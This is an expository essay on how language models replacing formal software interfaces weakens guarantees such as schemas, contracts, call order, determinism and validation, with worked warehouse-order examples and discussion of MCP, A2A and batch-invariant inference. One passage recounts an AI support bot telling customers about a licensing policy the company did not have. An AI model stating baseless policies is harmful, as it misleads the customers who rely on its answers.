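# What is lost when language models replace formal interfaces between software systems

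## Formal interfaces and the places where language models replace them

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from other programs, together with the form of each request and each reply. A phone app that shows tomorrow's weather sends a request to a weather service's API, gets back a small record of numbers and labels, and uses it to draw the forecast on the screen. Banks, shops, hospitals and shipping firms exchange data in the same way, mostly with no person watching. The two programs in an exchange often come from different companies whose engineers have never met, but the programs can work together because both sets of engineers follow the same published description of the API.

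Many of these exchanges now use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply to text. A model may write the request, convert one system's message for another, or produce the answer. An exchange is LLM-mediated if a model writes, reads or translates at least one of its messages at run time, while the systems are working and no programmer is there to check the result. What such an exchange loses depends on what the interface guaranteed and where in the exchange the model is used.

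### What a formal interface promises

Take an order system that tells a warehouse to ship goods. Conventionally it sends a short record:

```json
{
  "order_id": "SO-48213",
  "item_code": "BLU-0417",
  "quantity": 12,
  "unit": "each",
  "ship_by": "2027-04-03"
}
```

The record is written in JSON, the usual text format for such messages, with field names on the left and values on the right. It must satisfy a schema, which is a machine-readable description of a message's required fields, types and limits. A schema for this record would require all five fields, a whole number above zero for the quantity, one of a few units ("each", "case" or "pallet"), and dates in ISO format (year, month, day). Ordinary code at the warehouse can check a record against these rules almost instantly and reject it if it breaks one, a process called validation.

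Suppose the same instruction arrives as "please send a dozen of the blue ones by 3/4". A clerk who knows the customer might act on it without hesitating, but code has nothing to check because the sentence contains no item code, order ID or unit. The date is also ambiguous, since it means 4 March to an American and 3 April to most Europeans.

The contract of an interface is everything that both sides may rely on. It has four layers, and a schema describes only the first, the form of the message. Engineers call agreement on form syntactic interoperability. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) contrasts this with semantic interoperability, where both sides also interpret the data in the same way. A message contains a semantic error when it is valid under its schema but wrong in meaning or value, such as an order for 12 bottles when the customer wanted 12 cases.

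The second layer consists of conditions before and after a call. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel in the 1980s, built a whole method on them and named it design by contract. A precondition must hold when the caller makes the call, and meeting it is the caller's job. A postcondition must hold when the call returns, and that is the job of the program that received it. Computer scientists write the pair as {P} C {Q}: if P is true before command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For the warehouse, with *s* items in stock and an order for *q*, part of the contract would be

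{*s* ≥ *q*} ship(*q*) {*s*′ = *s* − *q*}

where *s*′ is the stock after shipping. The division also settles blame. If the order system asks for more than the warehouse holds, the caller is at fault. If the stock was there and thirteen boxes left the building, the warehouse software is. Most conditions of this kind lie beyond a schema, because their truth depends on the state of the warehouse and can't be read off the message.

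The next layer is the permitted sequence of calls. The order system must reserve stock before it ships, and it may cancel a reservation but not a parcel already on a lorry. Programmers often draw this layer as a state machine, a diagram of the states an order can be in and the moves allowed from each. The last layer is the list of declared errors, a finite set of failures with fixed names, such as OUT_OF_STOCK or UNKNOWN_ITEM. Because the names are fixed, the calling program can handle each error differently, for example by putting the goods on back-order in the first case and alerting a person in the second.

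The Nordic APIs blog post *How LLMs Are Breaking the API Contract (And Why That Matters)* gives a less academic list, which adds promises that behaviour will stay the same between releases unless the provider gives warning, and that new features won't break customers' existing connections. The best APIs are sometimes called boring, which the post treats as a compliment. It also notes that an API has a contract even if nobody has written it down.

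### The price of a formal interface

Connecting systems through formal interfaces is expensive. If the warehouse calls its field "qty" and counts in cases, somebody has to write an adapter, code that converts one system's messages into the form the other expects. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability* (Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers must build adapters in advance and that each one is specific to a pair of systems. Among *n* systems that all exchange data there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. A pair that sends data both ways may need two conversions. A new version of any one system can break every adapter attached to it. Marro and Torr add that each new version also requires testing and coordination, and conclude that many connections are never built because they would cost more than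 they seem to be worth.

A common standard would cut the number to one adapter per system. This has worked in some industries. Marro and Torr mention HL7 FHIR for health records and ISO 20022 for financial messages. Other industries have no generally accepted standard. Falcão and colleagues took their test case from farming, where many products need basic data on field boundaries but there are many ways to represent it. They attribute the problem partly to organisations themselves, because each company's data model reflects how that company works, and people in different firms find it hard to reach a shared understanding of formats.

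The most ambitious attempt to get around this was the Semantic Web, a family of standards from the World Wide Web Consortium. It was meant to let systems exchange data that neither had been designed for. Publishers would attach formal statements of meaning to their data, using terms from ontologies, which are shared vocabularies with defined relations between the terms. In the warehouse example, both firms would refer to one published definition of "case", and software could work out the rest. The standards have been available for decades, but Falcão and colleagues write that they "never took off completely". Critics complained that the technology was niche and costly to adopt, and some suspected that AI would make it redundant. Marro and Torr stress the labour of engineering ontologies and maintaining registries of schemas before any two systems benefit. People still had to agree on what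 a field meant, only at an earlier stage.

Falcão and colleagues observe that even when two firms both use web APIs and JSON, people have to read the documentation to learn how the data is structured and what it means. A fair comparison with language models has to count this as a weakness of formal interfaces. The schema for the order record can require the quantity to be an integer and restrict the unit to three words, but whether a "case" holds six bottles or twelve is written in a PDF or remembered by someone in purchasing.

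The case for replacement starts from the fact that language models can read documents and guess sensibly at what a field means. Marro and Torr make this case in its strongest form. They argue that today's online services are separate partly because of the technical work described above and partly because of strategy. A platform whose value grows with its number of users gains by making it hard to leave, so it has little reason to offer its rivals a good API. Language models weaken both barriers. Agents, by which they mean models that can also operate tools and web pages, can match the fields of two schemas and write the connecting code with little human help. They can also click through pages made for people, so a company can no longer keep other programs out by refusing to publish an API.

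For this last step, Marro and Torr cite WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. The best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. Marro and Torr call the result universal interoperability, meaning that any two digital services can exchange data, use each other's functions and coordinate work through AI-mediated adapters. Building a connection takes a few prompts instead of weeks of engineering. Small organisations with little IT staff, such as charities and local administrations, stand to gain the most, along with users who could change platforms and keep their contacts.

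The economic part of this argument seems right. Laws that force platforms to open up, such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act, have been slow and narrow by comparison. The WebArena figures are weaker support than they might appear, because they measure access. Humans score 78%, and no warehouse would keep an API that carried out only that share of its valid orders. Marro and Torr themselves expect security holes, technical debt and legal friction. They also cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation", on how people who only monitor a process become worse at stepping in when it fails.

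The loss depends largely on what the model replaces. If two systems had no connection because nobody would pay for one, even a connection with weak guarantees may be a clear improvement. But using a model to replace a working typed connection gives up guarantees that somebody has already paid for.

### Four places for a model

In the mildest arrangement, the model calls a typed API. It reads a customer's email containing the sentence about the blue ones and writes a tool call, which consists of a program's name, here something like ship_goods, and a value for each argument. Ordinary software then executes the call. The warehouse's code is unchanged, so all four layers are still there on the receiving side. The code validates the record, checks the stock, blocks shipment of unreserved goods, and returns OUT_OF_STOCK when none are left.

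The caller's half of the contract has weakened. A programmer who writes a conventional client reads the documentation once, and the client then copies the item code and quantity from a database. The model chooses those values again for every email. The warehouse can reject an item code that doesn't exist, but not a valid code for a different blue product. The order of calls is guaranteed only as far as the warehouse enforces it, and many APIs rely on the client to make calls in the right order. Declared errors still come back with their fixed names, but the model may retry, give up or carry on, whereas a conventional client had a written branch for each error. Nordic APIs reports that AI tools regularly disregard specifications, ignore limits on authentication and request rates, and produce invalid calls, though this is a complaint from practitioners and no count is given.

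A model can also translate between two typed APIs. For example, it can convert an order system's record into one with the different fields and names that a warehouse system requires. Both systems keep their formal record formats, so code can validate the model's output against the warehouse's schema before passing it on. But no formal statement requires the two records to mean the same thing. The warehouse system still applies its own conditions, but a wrong quantity meets all of them if it is in stock. The sequence of calls carries over easily if both systems work in the same steps. If the warehouse system requires a separate reservation call and the order system has no equivalent, the model has to supply it. Errors returned to the order system also need translating.

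Falcão and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a record for "Alice J. Smith" of London that has to fit a format with only a first name and a family name. The correct output drops the initial and the whole address because the target has no place for them. This loss is harmless if the receiver only needs a name but serious if the message is a delivery note, and neither schema distinguishes the two cases. Falcão and colleagues tested two methods. In direct conversion, the model rewrites every message itself. Their best model converted nearly every record correctly this way, but did worse when the task required a change of units. In the other method, the model writes a conversion program, which then converts the messages, including later ones in the same format, without involving the model.

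The third possibility is that a model answers in place of a service. Suppose a model, rather than a stock program, answers the warehouse's stock enquiries, and it replies with a record that has 340 in the field "available". The record has the right form, but the postcondition is lost because nothing connects that number to the stock on the shelves, unless someone gives the model a way to query the real inventory. Without stored records in the surrounding software, nothing enforces the order of calls either, so the model may confirm a request to ship a cancelled order. The model can still return the declared errors, but no check triggers them.

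Nordic APIs recounts a case of this kind that *The New York Times* reported. An AI technical support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, told customers that they could no longer use the product on more than one machine. The company had no such policy. A support desk isn't an API, but a program that asked the bot about licence terms would have received the same well-formed but baseless answer.

Finally, two models can exchange ordinary language. The order system's model sends "please send a dozen of the blue ones by 3/4" to the warehouse's model, and that sentence is the whole interface at the handoff, the point where one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. None of the four layers remains. There is no schema to satisfy, the only conditions are those the two models infer, no rule sets the order of messages, and a failure is reported in another sentence or not at all.

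Each model may still have a typed system behind it. Falcão and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Lehmann in which every API gets its own LLM translator and the translators exchange messages in natural language. The proposal was still only an idea when they wrote. Each translator would need to handle only its own system, so a hundred systems would need a hundred translators and no pairwise adapters. But the record above would be turned into a sentence and then back into a record, and validation could pass at both ends even if one system sent 12 single items and the other received 12 cases.

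### What MCP and A2A fix, and what they leave to prose

Deployed systems seldom exchange sentences without some formal structure around them. Two open protocols now provide that structure. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how an agent uses a tool or a resource, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) covers how one agent delegates work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, takes this division from the A2A specification and adds that an agent that accepts work over A2A will often call MCP tools to complete it. MCP therefore belongs mainly to the first arrangement, where a model calls a typed API, and A2A to the last.

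The base specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires every MCP message to follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for writing a remote call as JSON with a method name, parameters and an ID. The rules for tools, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), are stricter for inputs than for outputs. Each tool must have an input schema, and the server that offers the tool must validate all inputs. An output schema is optional, but if a tool has one, the server's structured results must fit it, and the client should check that they do.

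Even here, meaning is still expressed in prose. In the specification's examples, one weather tool returns a line of text with a temperature of 72°F. Another returns the number 22.5, and only an English phrase in the field's description shows that this is in Celsius. A program that validated the reply would also accept 72 in that field. Preconditions are expressed in prose too. A sample error in the same document reads "Invalid departure date: must be in the future", which is a precondition in Meyer's sense, but the caller first learns of it from this English sentence after violating it. Tools may also carry annotations about their behaviour, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server.

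The order of calls changed most recently. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, which had let a server remember what happened earlier on a connection (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A server that needs memory now returns a handle, such as the basket ID "bsk_a1b2c3", and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument in the next call. This helps operators a lot, because a server that used to need a shared store of sessions can now run behind a simple load balancer, according to the announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the link between "create a basket" and "add an item" now depends on the model carrying the ID forward. Under the protocol's guidance, even the rule that a basket expires after 24 hours should be in the tool's description, where the model can read it.

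MCP reports errors in two ways. A request for a tool that doesn't exist returns a numeric code. A failure inside the tool, such as an out-of-stock item in a warehouse system, returns a result with the flag isError set to true, usually with a text explanation. The text is there so that a model can correct its arguments and try again. The flag is formal, but MCP has no standard list of failure types to go with it.

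A2A formalizes different parts of the interface. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0, which the Linux Foundation describes as the first stable specification, froze in March 2026. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines four main objects. An agent card is a JSON document that an agent publishes about itself, a task is a unit of work, a message is one turn of communication, and an artifact is what the task produces. A task is always in one of nine states, including submitted, working, completed, failed and "input required". Sending a message to a task that has ended returns a named error, one of nine that the protocol adds to the usual ones, such as failed authentication. A2A therefore fully formalizes the permitted order of steps and the declared errors for the life of a task.

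A2A doesn't formally specify the work that one agent asks another to do. An agent card lists skills, each of which must have an identifier, a name, a description and tags. A skill may also include example prompts and the media types it accepts, but it has no field for an input schema. A message can carry plain text, a file or any JSON value, so the order system could send either the typed record or the sentence about the blue ones, and both would be valid A2A messages. Ghumare's sample client sends the text "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". Ghumare thinks a skill's example prompts are closer to product copy than to documentation, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

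Much of this follows from A2A's deliberate choice to treat the other agent as opaque, with its tools, memory and plans hidden. The rule that stock must be reserved before shipping is therefore inside the warehouse's agent and outside the protocol. The state "completed" means that the agent has reported success, but it doesn't guarantee that twelve items have left the building. The protocol also doesn't guarantee that sending a message is idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. Agents may use the message ID to detect duplicates, but if the warehouse's agent doesn't, an order system that resends after a dropped connection may get 24 items instead of twelve. Two firms can close some of these gaps with A2A extensions, which can define types for a message's metadata, but to do so they have to agree on a formal interface and write it down.

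The formal parts of these protocols also fail in ordinary ways. Ghumare, who wrote an early guide to A2A, warns that almost everything in the guides from 2025, "mine included", is now wrong at the level of individual fields. The agent card's single URL has become a list, and the card itself has moved to a different address, so a client written from last year's documentation would look for it in the wrong place. Providers make mistakes too. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a page of the API directory APIs.io, grades the cards of 421 providers against version 1.0.0 and finds 258 conformant, or about 61%. Because agent cards have a published definition, code can detect that a required field is missing, though it can't detect that a skill's description is out of date.

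## Determinism: whether the same request gets the same answer

The client program in a conventional order system builds each record by fixed rules, so the same database row always produces the same JSON. Computer scientists call a program deterministic if the same input always yields the same output. A language model that turns a customer's email into a tool call usually isn't deterministic. People use the word loosely for four different properties, and how much harm this does depends on which of them the system needs.

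Suppose a model receives the email "please send a dozen of the blue ones by 3/4" on two occasions. If it is strictly deterministic, it writes exactly the same characters both times. Sameness of meaning is a weaker requirement. Two records that list the same fields in a different sequence are different strings, but the warehouse ships the same goods. Robustness to rewording means that a differently worded email, such as "could we have 12 blue ones by 3/4?", should lead to the same shipment. Version stability means that the original email still leads to that shipment after the provider replaces the model with a newer one. Strict determinism guarantees sameness of meaning for repeated emails, but it does not guarantee robustness to rewording or version stability.

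Many conventional services also give different answers to the same request. A stock enquiry returns 340 in the morning and 328 in the afternoon, and every new order gets a new ID. Their contracts still require the number to match the inventory at that moment and the ID to be unique. Many different outputs can satisfy the same postcondition, so {P} C {Q} can hold even when C is nondeterministic. An engineer can also find the cause of the variation, and restoring yesterday's stock database brings back yesterday's answer. A model's reply can change even when the email, the warehouse and the model are all unchanged, and often no postcondition limits how much.

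### Why temperature 0 doesn't give identical outputs

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score *z* for every possible next token, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Lowering *T* moves probability towards the highest-scoring token, and by convention *T* = 0 means always taking that token. A seed, the starting number for the random generator, can fix the draws at higher temperatures. With either method the output should repeat if the scores are exactly the same each time, but on a shared server they usually differ.

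Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the usual explanation for varying answers, that thousands of parallel cores on a graphics chip (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. The computation that produces a model's scores typically contains no step in which the finishing order matters, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

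The variation starts with rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of its steps. For example, a computer might keep three significant digits and compute a token's score as the sum of 123, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A core that adds from left to right gets 123.4, rounds it to 123, and repeats this at each step, so the score stays at 123. A second core that adds the four small numbers first gets 1.6, then 123 + 1.6 = 124.6, which rounds to 125. A competing token with a score of 124 would rank higher than this one on the first core but lower on the second.

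Servers process many users' requests together in batches because this is much cheaper, and the batch size determines the order in which the computer adds numbers. In a large batch, there is enough work for each core to add up one request's numbers by itself. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a request's sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so a customer who sends the same email twice can get two slightly different sets of scores.

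Real computers keep more digits than this, so the differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens almost tie. But a long reply has many near-ties, and once one token differs, the model generates everything after it from different preceding text. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with replies of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but a program that stored the birthplace in a field would hold a different value depending on which reply it received.

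Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, give a definition that makes the requirement precise. In slightly simplified notation, the output is

*y* = *F*(*x*, *s*, *M*, *D*, *B*)

where *x* is the prompt, *s* the seed, *M* the model, *D* the deployment (serving software, GPUs and their settings) and *B* the state of the batch. A server is batch-invariant if changing *B* never changes *y*. *B* includes more than other users' requests. Servers often store the work they have done on the start of a prompt and reuse it, which also regroups the additions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies this effect with requests sent one at a time, so that traffic can't be the explanation.

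The remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical, but the kernels were slower. On a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab measured 26 seconds for 1,000 short replies with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel, which is still about 60% longer than normal. Developers of the serving program SGLang later reduced the overhead to roughly 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), but *Same Request, Different Answer* points out that SGLang's published benchmarks ran with the reuse of stored prompts switched off.

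### What software and providers offered by late 2026

A firm that runs its own model can now have determinism if it accepts the drawbacks. The *Batch Invariance* page in the documentation for vLLM, another popular serving program, describes a mode that an operator turns on with a single setting. The mode was still in beta in November 2026. Its developers have verified it on a list of open models that includes DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The examples use a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, so a deterministic server can still use sampling.

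Speed has been the main obstacle to deterministic inference. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one request that needs determinism joins a running batch and forces the whole batch onto slower kernels, cutting throughput by 56%. It suggests that this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Xin and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system fixes the choice of kernel in advance for each kind of workload. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. But the settings have to suit the traffic. In the worst case, settings tuned for one kind of workload took 4.17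 times as long on another.

Customers of hosted models have fewer options. Anthropic's *migration guide* says that its API has rejected any non-default temperature since Claude Opus 4.7, and that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Anthropic also instructs users of its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to leave the temperature out. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed that gives "(mostly) deterministic" outputs and a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI alters its configuration. On OpenAI's forum, a user complains in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI has marked the seed as deprecated in one API and left it out of the newer one. Microsoft's *reproducible output* page warns that replies can vary even when the seed and fingerprint both match.

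Cohere's *Temperature* page, by contrast, says that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output". This is true of the sampling step, but Cohere's servers would also have to be batch-invariant for the service to always return the same output.

### How often the answer itself changes

Most of the variation described so far is harmless. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 school maths problems of the GSM8K benchmark at temperature 0 and varied only the load, running eight problems at a time, then 64, then all at once. With the standard software, the wording changed on 790 problems (60%), but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, the numbers were 484 and 16. Accuracy barely moved because about as many answers became right as became wrong, so an accuracy score can't reveal this kind of instability. In a warehouse, 2.5% of orders would be a lot to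 have depend on how busy the model's server is.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests a broader kind of consistency. Its 544 questions involve tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture or reordering a string of letters. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that have changed names, rearranged clauses or a different picture layout. Every model answered every question six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the probability that four tries on each of a family's four questions, 16 in all, are all correct.

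Even one wrong answer lowers this score sharply. If a model gets *c* of its six tries right, the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all right is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from *n*. For five right out of six, that is 5/15, or one third. A family's score is the product of these probabilities for its four questions.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on one try but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The figures for four of the 18 models show where the drop occurs:

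| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, is very consistent when asked exactly the same question again. The share of questions it can answer is only 0.4 percentage points higher than the share it answers correctly every time. Most of its losses come from particular variants that it gets wrong repeatedly. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, the gap is 31 points. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score comes from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

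These figures need some care when applied to software interfaces. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. The variants can also have different correct answers, so they aren't pure rewordings. They test whether success on one variant predicts success on the others, and it predicts surprisingly little. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. A developer who had tested only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

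### When the provider changes the model

Conventional API providers change their software too, but they normally number the versions and announce changes that will break a customer's code. Model providers do some of this. Anthropic's guide for moving to Claude Opus 5 is detailed, and much of it covers behavior that no schema would describe. Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than its predecessor and makes fewer tool calls by default. Models from Opus 4.6 on may escape characters in JSON differently, which doesn't affect a proper parser but can break code that compares raw strings. Claude models from version 4.5 on keep a line break at the end of a text argument, where earlier ones dropped it. A warehouse that looks up "BLU-0417" by exact match could start rejecting a valid item code because of the extra line break.

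A newer model that is better on average can still be worse on a particular request. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The rate is a conditional probability:

negative flip rate = Pr(new version wrong | old version right)

In a study of successive releases of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five main comparisons. Yet on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. These are small models from 2023 to 2025, so the rates may well be lower for current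 ones. But an update can break what worked before in a model of any size, because retraining changes the whole model at once, whereas a programmer who fixes a bug in an adapter can leave the other lines alone.

Some changes come without an announcement. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities each endpoint returned for a single token and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose published weights might lead customers to expect consistent behavior from month to month. Nobody outside the providers could confirm the changes, but one provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly.

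There is less evidence on how such changes affect behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at a newer version, so the customer had at least some warning. Behaviour may also have changed under a dated name, which ought to be safer. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect averaging 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same protocol and the same dated version of GPT-4o. The paper attributes this to a silent update, which is plausible, but a fault in the test software could also produce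 eight scores of exactly zero, and this is a single case.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which is closer to everyday interface work, reports a small manual comparison of Claude versions. One version wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, another wrapped its output in extra metadata, and others changed the type of error their code raised. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. Ordinary sampling or a change by Anthropic could explain that last result equally well, and a customer can't easily tell which was responsible.

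### Tests, caches and replays

Programmers protect working software with regression tests, which run fixed inputs after every change and compare the outputs with stored ones. If the wording changes 60% of the time, comparing strings doesn't work, so a test has to check the meaning, for example that the quantity is 12 and the unit is "each". Even then, an unchanged system can fail. If each of 200 such tests has an independent 1% chance of a stray failure, they all pass only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Tests can also miss real faults. If a model misreads one kind of email one time in 40, a single run will miss the fault 97.5% of the time, and a tester needs about 120 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

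*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing versions *t* and *t* + 1 of a system:

*D* = Pr(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

Here *g* is the kind of outcome that a version chooses for request *x*, such as answering, refusing, passing the matter to a person or authorising an action. A value above zero identifies the requests that someone should inspect, though some outcomes may have improved. *RADE* acknowledges that the measure misses changes within the same kind of outcome. If the old version shipped 12 bottles and the new one ships 12 cases, both have authorised a shipment and *D* is zero. The measure also needs a baseline, because repeating a request to the same version can change the answer. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that this happened 2.8% and 7.0% of the time in a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, so a 5% difference between two releases might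 be only noise.

Testing before a release isn't enough if the provider can change the model afterwards. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends running prompt-level tests continuously and gives the example of a travel assistant that gradually stops listing non-stop flights first. Monitors that track errors and response times don't detect this change, because the replies still arrive on time and return no errors.

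*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses the near-ties described earlier to detect changes to a model with few tokens. It searches for prompts on which two tokens almost tie for first place, since even a slight alteration to the model shifts the balance between them. Such prompts are easy to find on most commercial models, and the method has been used to monitor 131 endpoints. It can show that a model has changed, but a customer still has to check whether the change affects orders.

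A conventional cache stores the reply to a request and returns it when the same request comes again, which is safe as long as the underlying data hasn't changed. A cache in front of a model makes the replies to exact repeats identical, but it keeps the first reply even if that reply was wrong. It doesn't help with a reworded email, and after a model update it keeps returning the old model's replies until somebody clears it. For structured records, a system can instead store a conversion program written by the model, so that ordinary code handles every later message and not only exact repeats.

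The loss is most serious when something has gone wrong. If the warehouse sent 12 cases instead of 12 bottles, an engineer with a conventional client can feed the logged input through the same version of the code, watch the error happen and change one thing at a time until it stops. To do this with a model, the engineer must keep every argument of *F* the same except the batch: the prompt, the seed, the model, and the deployment down to its GPU settings. Xin and colleagues show that this is possible. They replayed 512 seeded replies to maths problems alongside different traffic, and all of them came out identical, bit for bit. But the original run must have been deterministic too. Turning the mode on after the error produces a repeatable answer, which may differ from the answer that caused the error.

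With a hosted model, the customer controls only the prompt and perhaps the seed. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model a provider serves may no longer be the one described in its compliance documents, so an auditor who has the right documents may still be examining the wrong system. An investigator usually wants to know what the model would have written if the email had said "12 bottles", but even a complete log of prompts and tool calls shows only what the model did write.

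### Whether determinism is worth having

The effort to make models deterministic may be aimed at the wrong property, since a deterministic model can be wrong every time. In Xin and colleagues' test, SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.6% on the maths problems, while the standard software scored between 93.7% and 94.0%. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors on *Humanity's First Exam* are stable, so determinism would preserve them. Fixing the order of additions doesn't remove the near-ties either. It only settles each of them the same way for one exact input, and an extra comma in the email makes a different input. Variation can also be useful, because different answers to the same question show that the model is uncertain, and a program can detect this by sending the question twice.

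Programmers value determinism in conventional code, even though the code is often wrong, because a bug that appears every time is the easiest kind to find. Determinism is less useful when a model reads customer emails. A typed client receives records of a few known shapes, so one test can stand for thousands of future messages, but customers seldom send exactly the same email twice. A guarantee about identical inputs therefore covers very few future emails, and the rewording results are the better guide to how a model will perform on them.

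The sceptic is right about accuracy in daily use, but not about testing and investigation, where engineers repeat exact inputs on purpose. vLLM's documentation recommends its deterministic mode for similar work, chiefly debugging, testing and training. Even there, the guarantee is not fully reliable. monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a test in vLLM's code that runs one prompt through two decoding methods at temperature 0 and checks that the outputs are equal. With batch invariance switched on, the test still failed occasionally on some GPUs.

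## Validation: what a schema check can and cannot establish

A validator is ordinary code, so it returns the same result for the same record every time, even if a language model wrote the record. This makes validation the easiest guarantee to keep when a model replaces a conventional client. But passing validation is weaker evidence that a record is correct when a model has filled in the fields.

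### What a validator checks

A validator works through several levels. It starts by parsing the text, and one missing bracket is enough to make it reject the message. It then checks that every required field is present, that each value has the right type, that a value such as the unit is on the list of permitted ones, and that numbers, dates and codes fit their limits and patterns. Schemas can also hold conditional rules, for example that an order in pallets must include a pallet size. Suppose a model turns "please send a dozen of the blue ones by 3/4" into this record:

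```json
{
  "order_id": "SO-48213",
  "item_code": "BLU-0417",
  "quantity": "a dozen",
  "unit": "bottles",
  "ship_by": "3/4"
}
```

The record parses and has all five fields, but three of the values are invalid. "a dozen" is text where the schema requires a whole number, "bottles" is not a permitted unit, and "3/4" is not an ISO date. The warehouse rejects the order, and the model tries again:

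```json
{
  "order_id": "SO-48213",
  "item_code": "BLU-0417",
  "quantity": 12,
  "unit": "case",
  "ship_by": "2027-03-04"
}
```

This record passes at every level. But the customer, who is British, wanted twelve single bottles by 3 April, and the warehouse will now send twelve cases a month early.

A stricter schema wouldn't solve the problem. Another customer might want twelve cases by 4 March, and the same record would then be correct. Any check that reads only the record will accept both orders or reject both. Telling them apart requires information outside the record, such as the email, the customer's past orders or an answer from the customer.

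Some systems add a second check after the schema check. *Gecko* (2026), a simulation environment for tool calls, has a language model review the arguments after the type check. The model looks for values that conflict with a field's description or with common sense, such as an interest rate outside the range from 0 to 1, and is told to accept a value if it is uncertain. This catches some mistakes that a schema misses. It probably wouldn't catch the order for twelve cases, because that is a sensible quantity to order.

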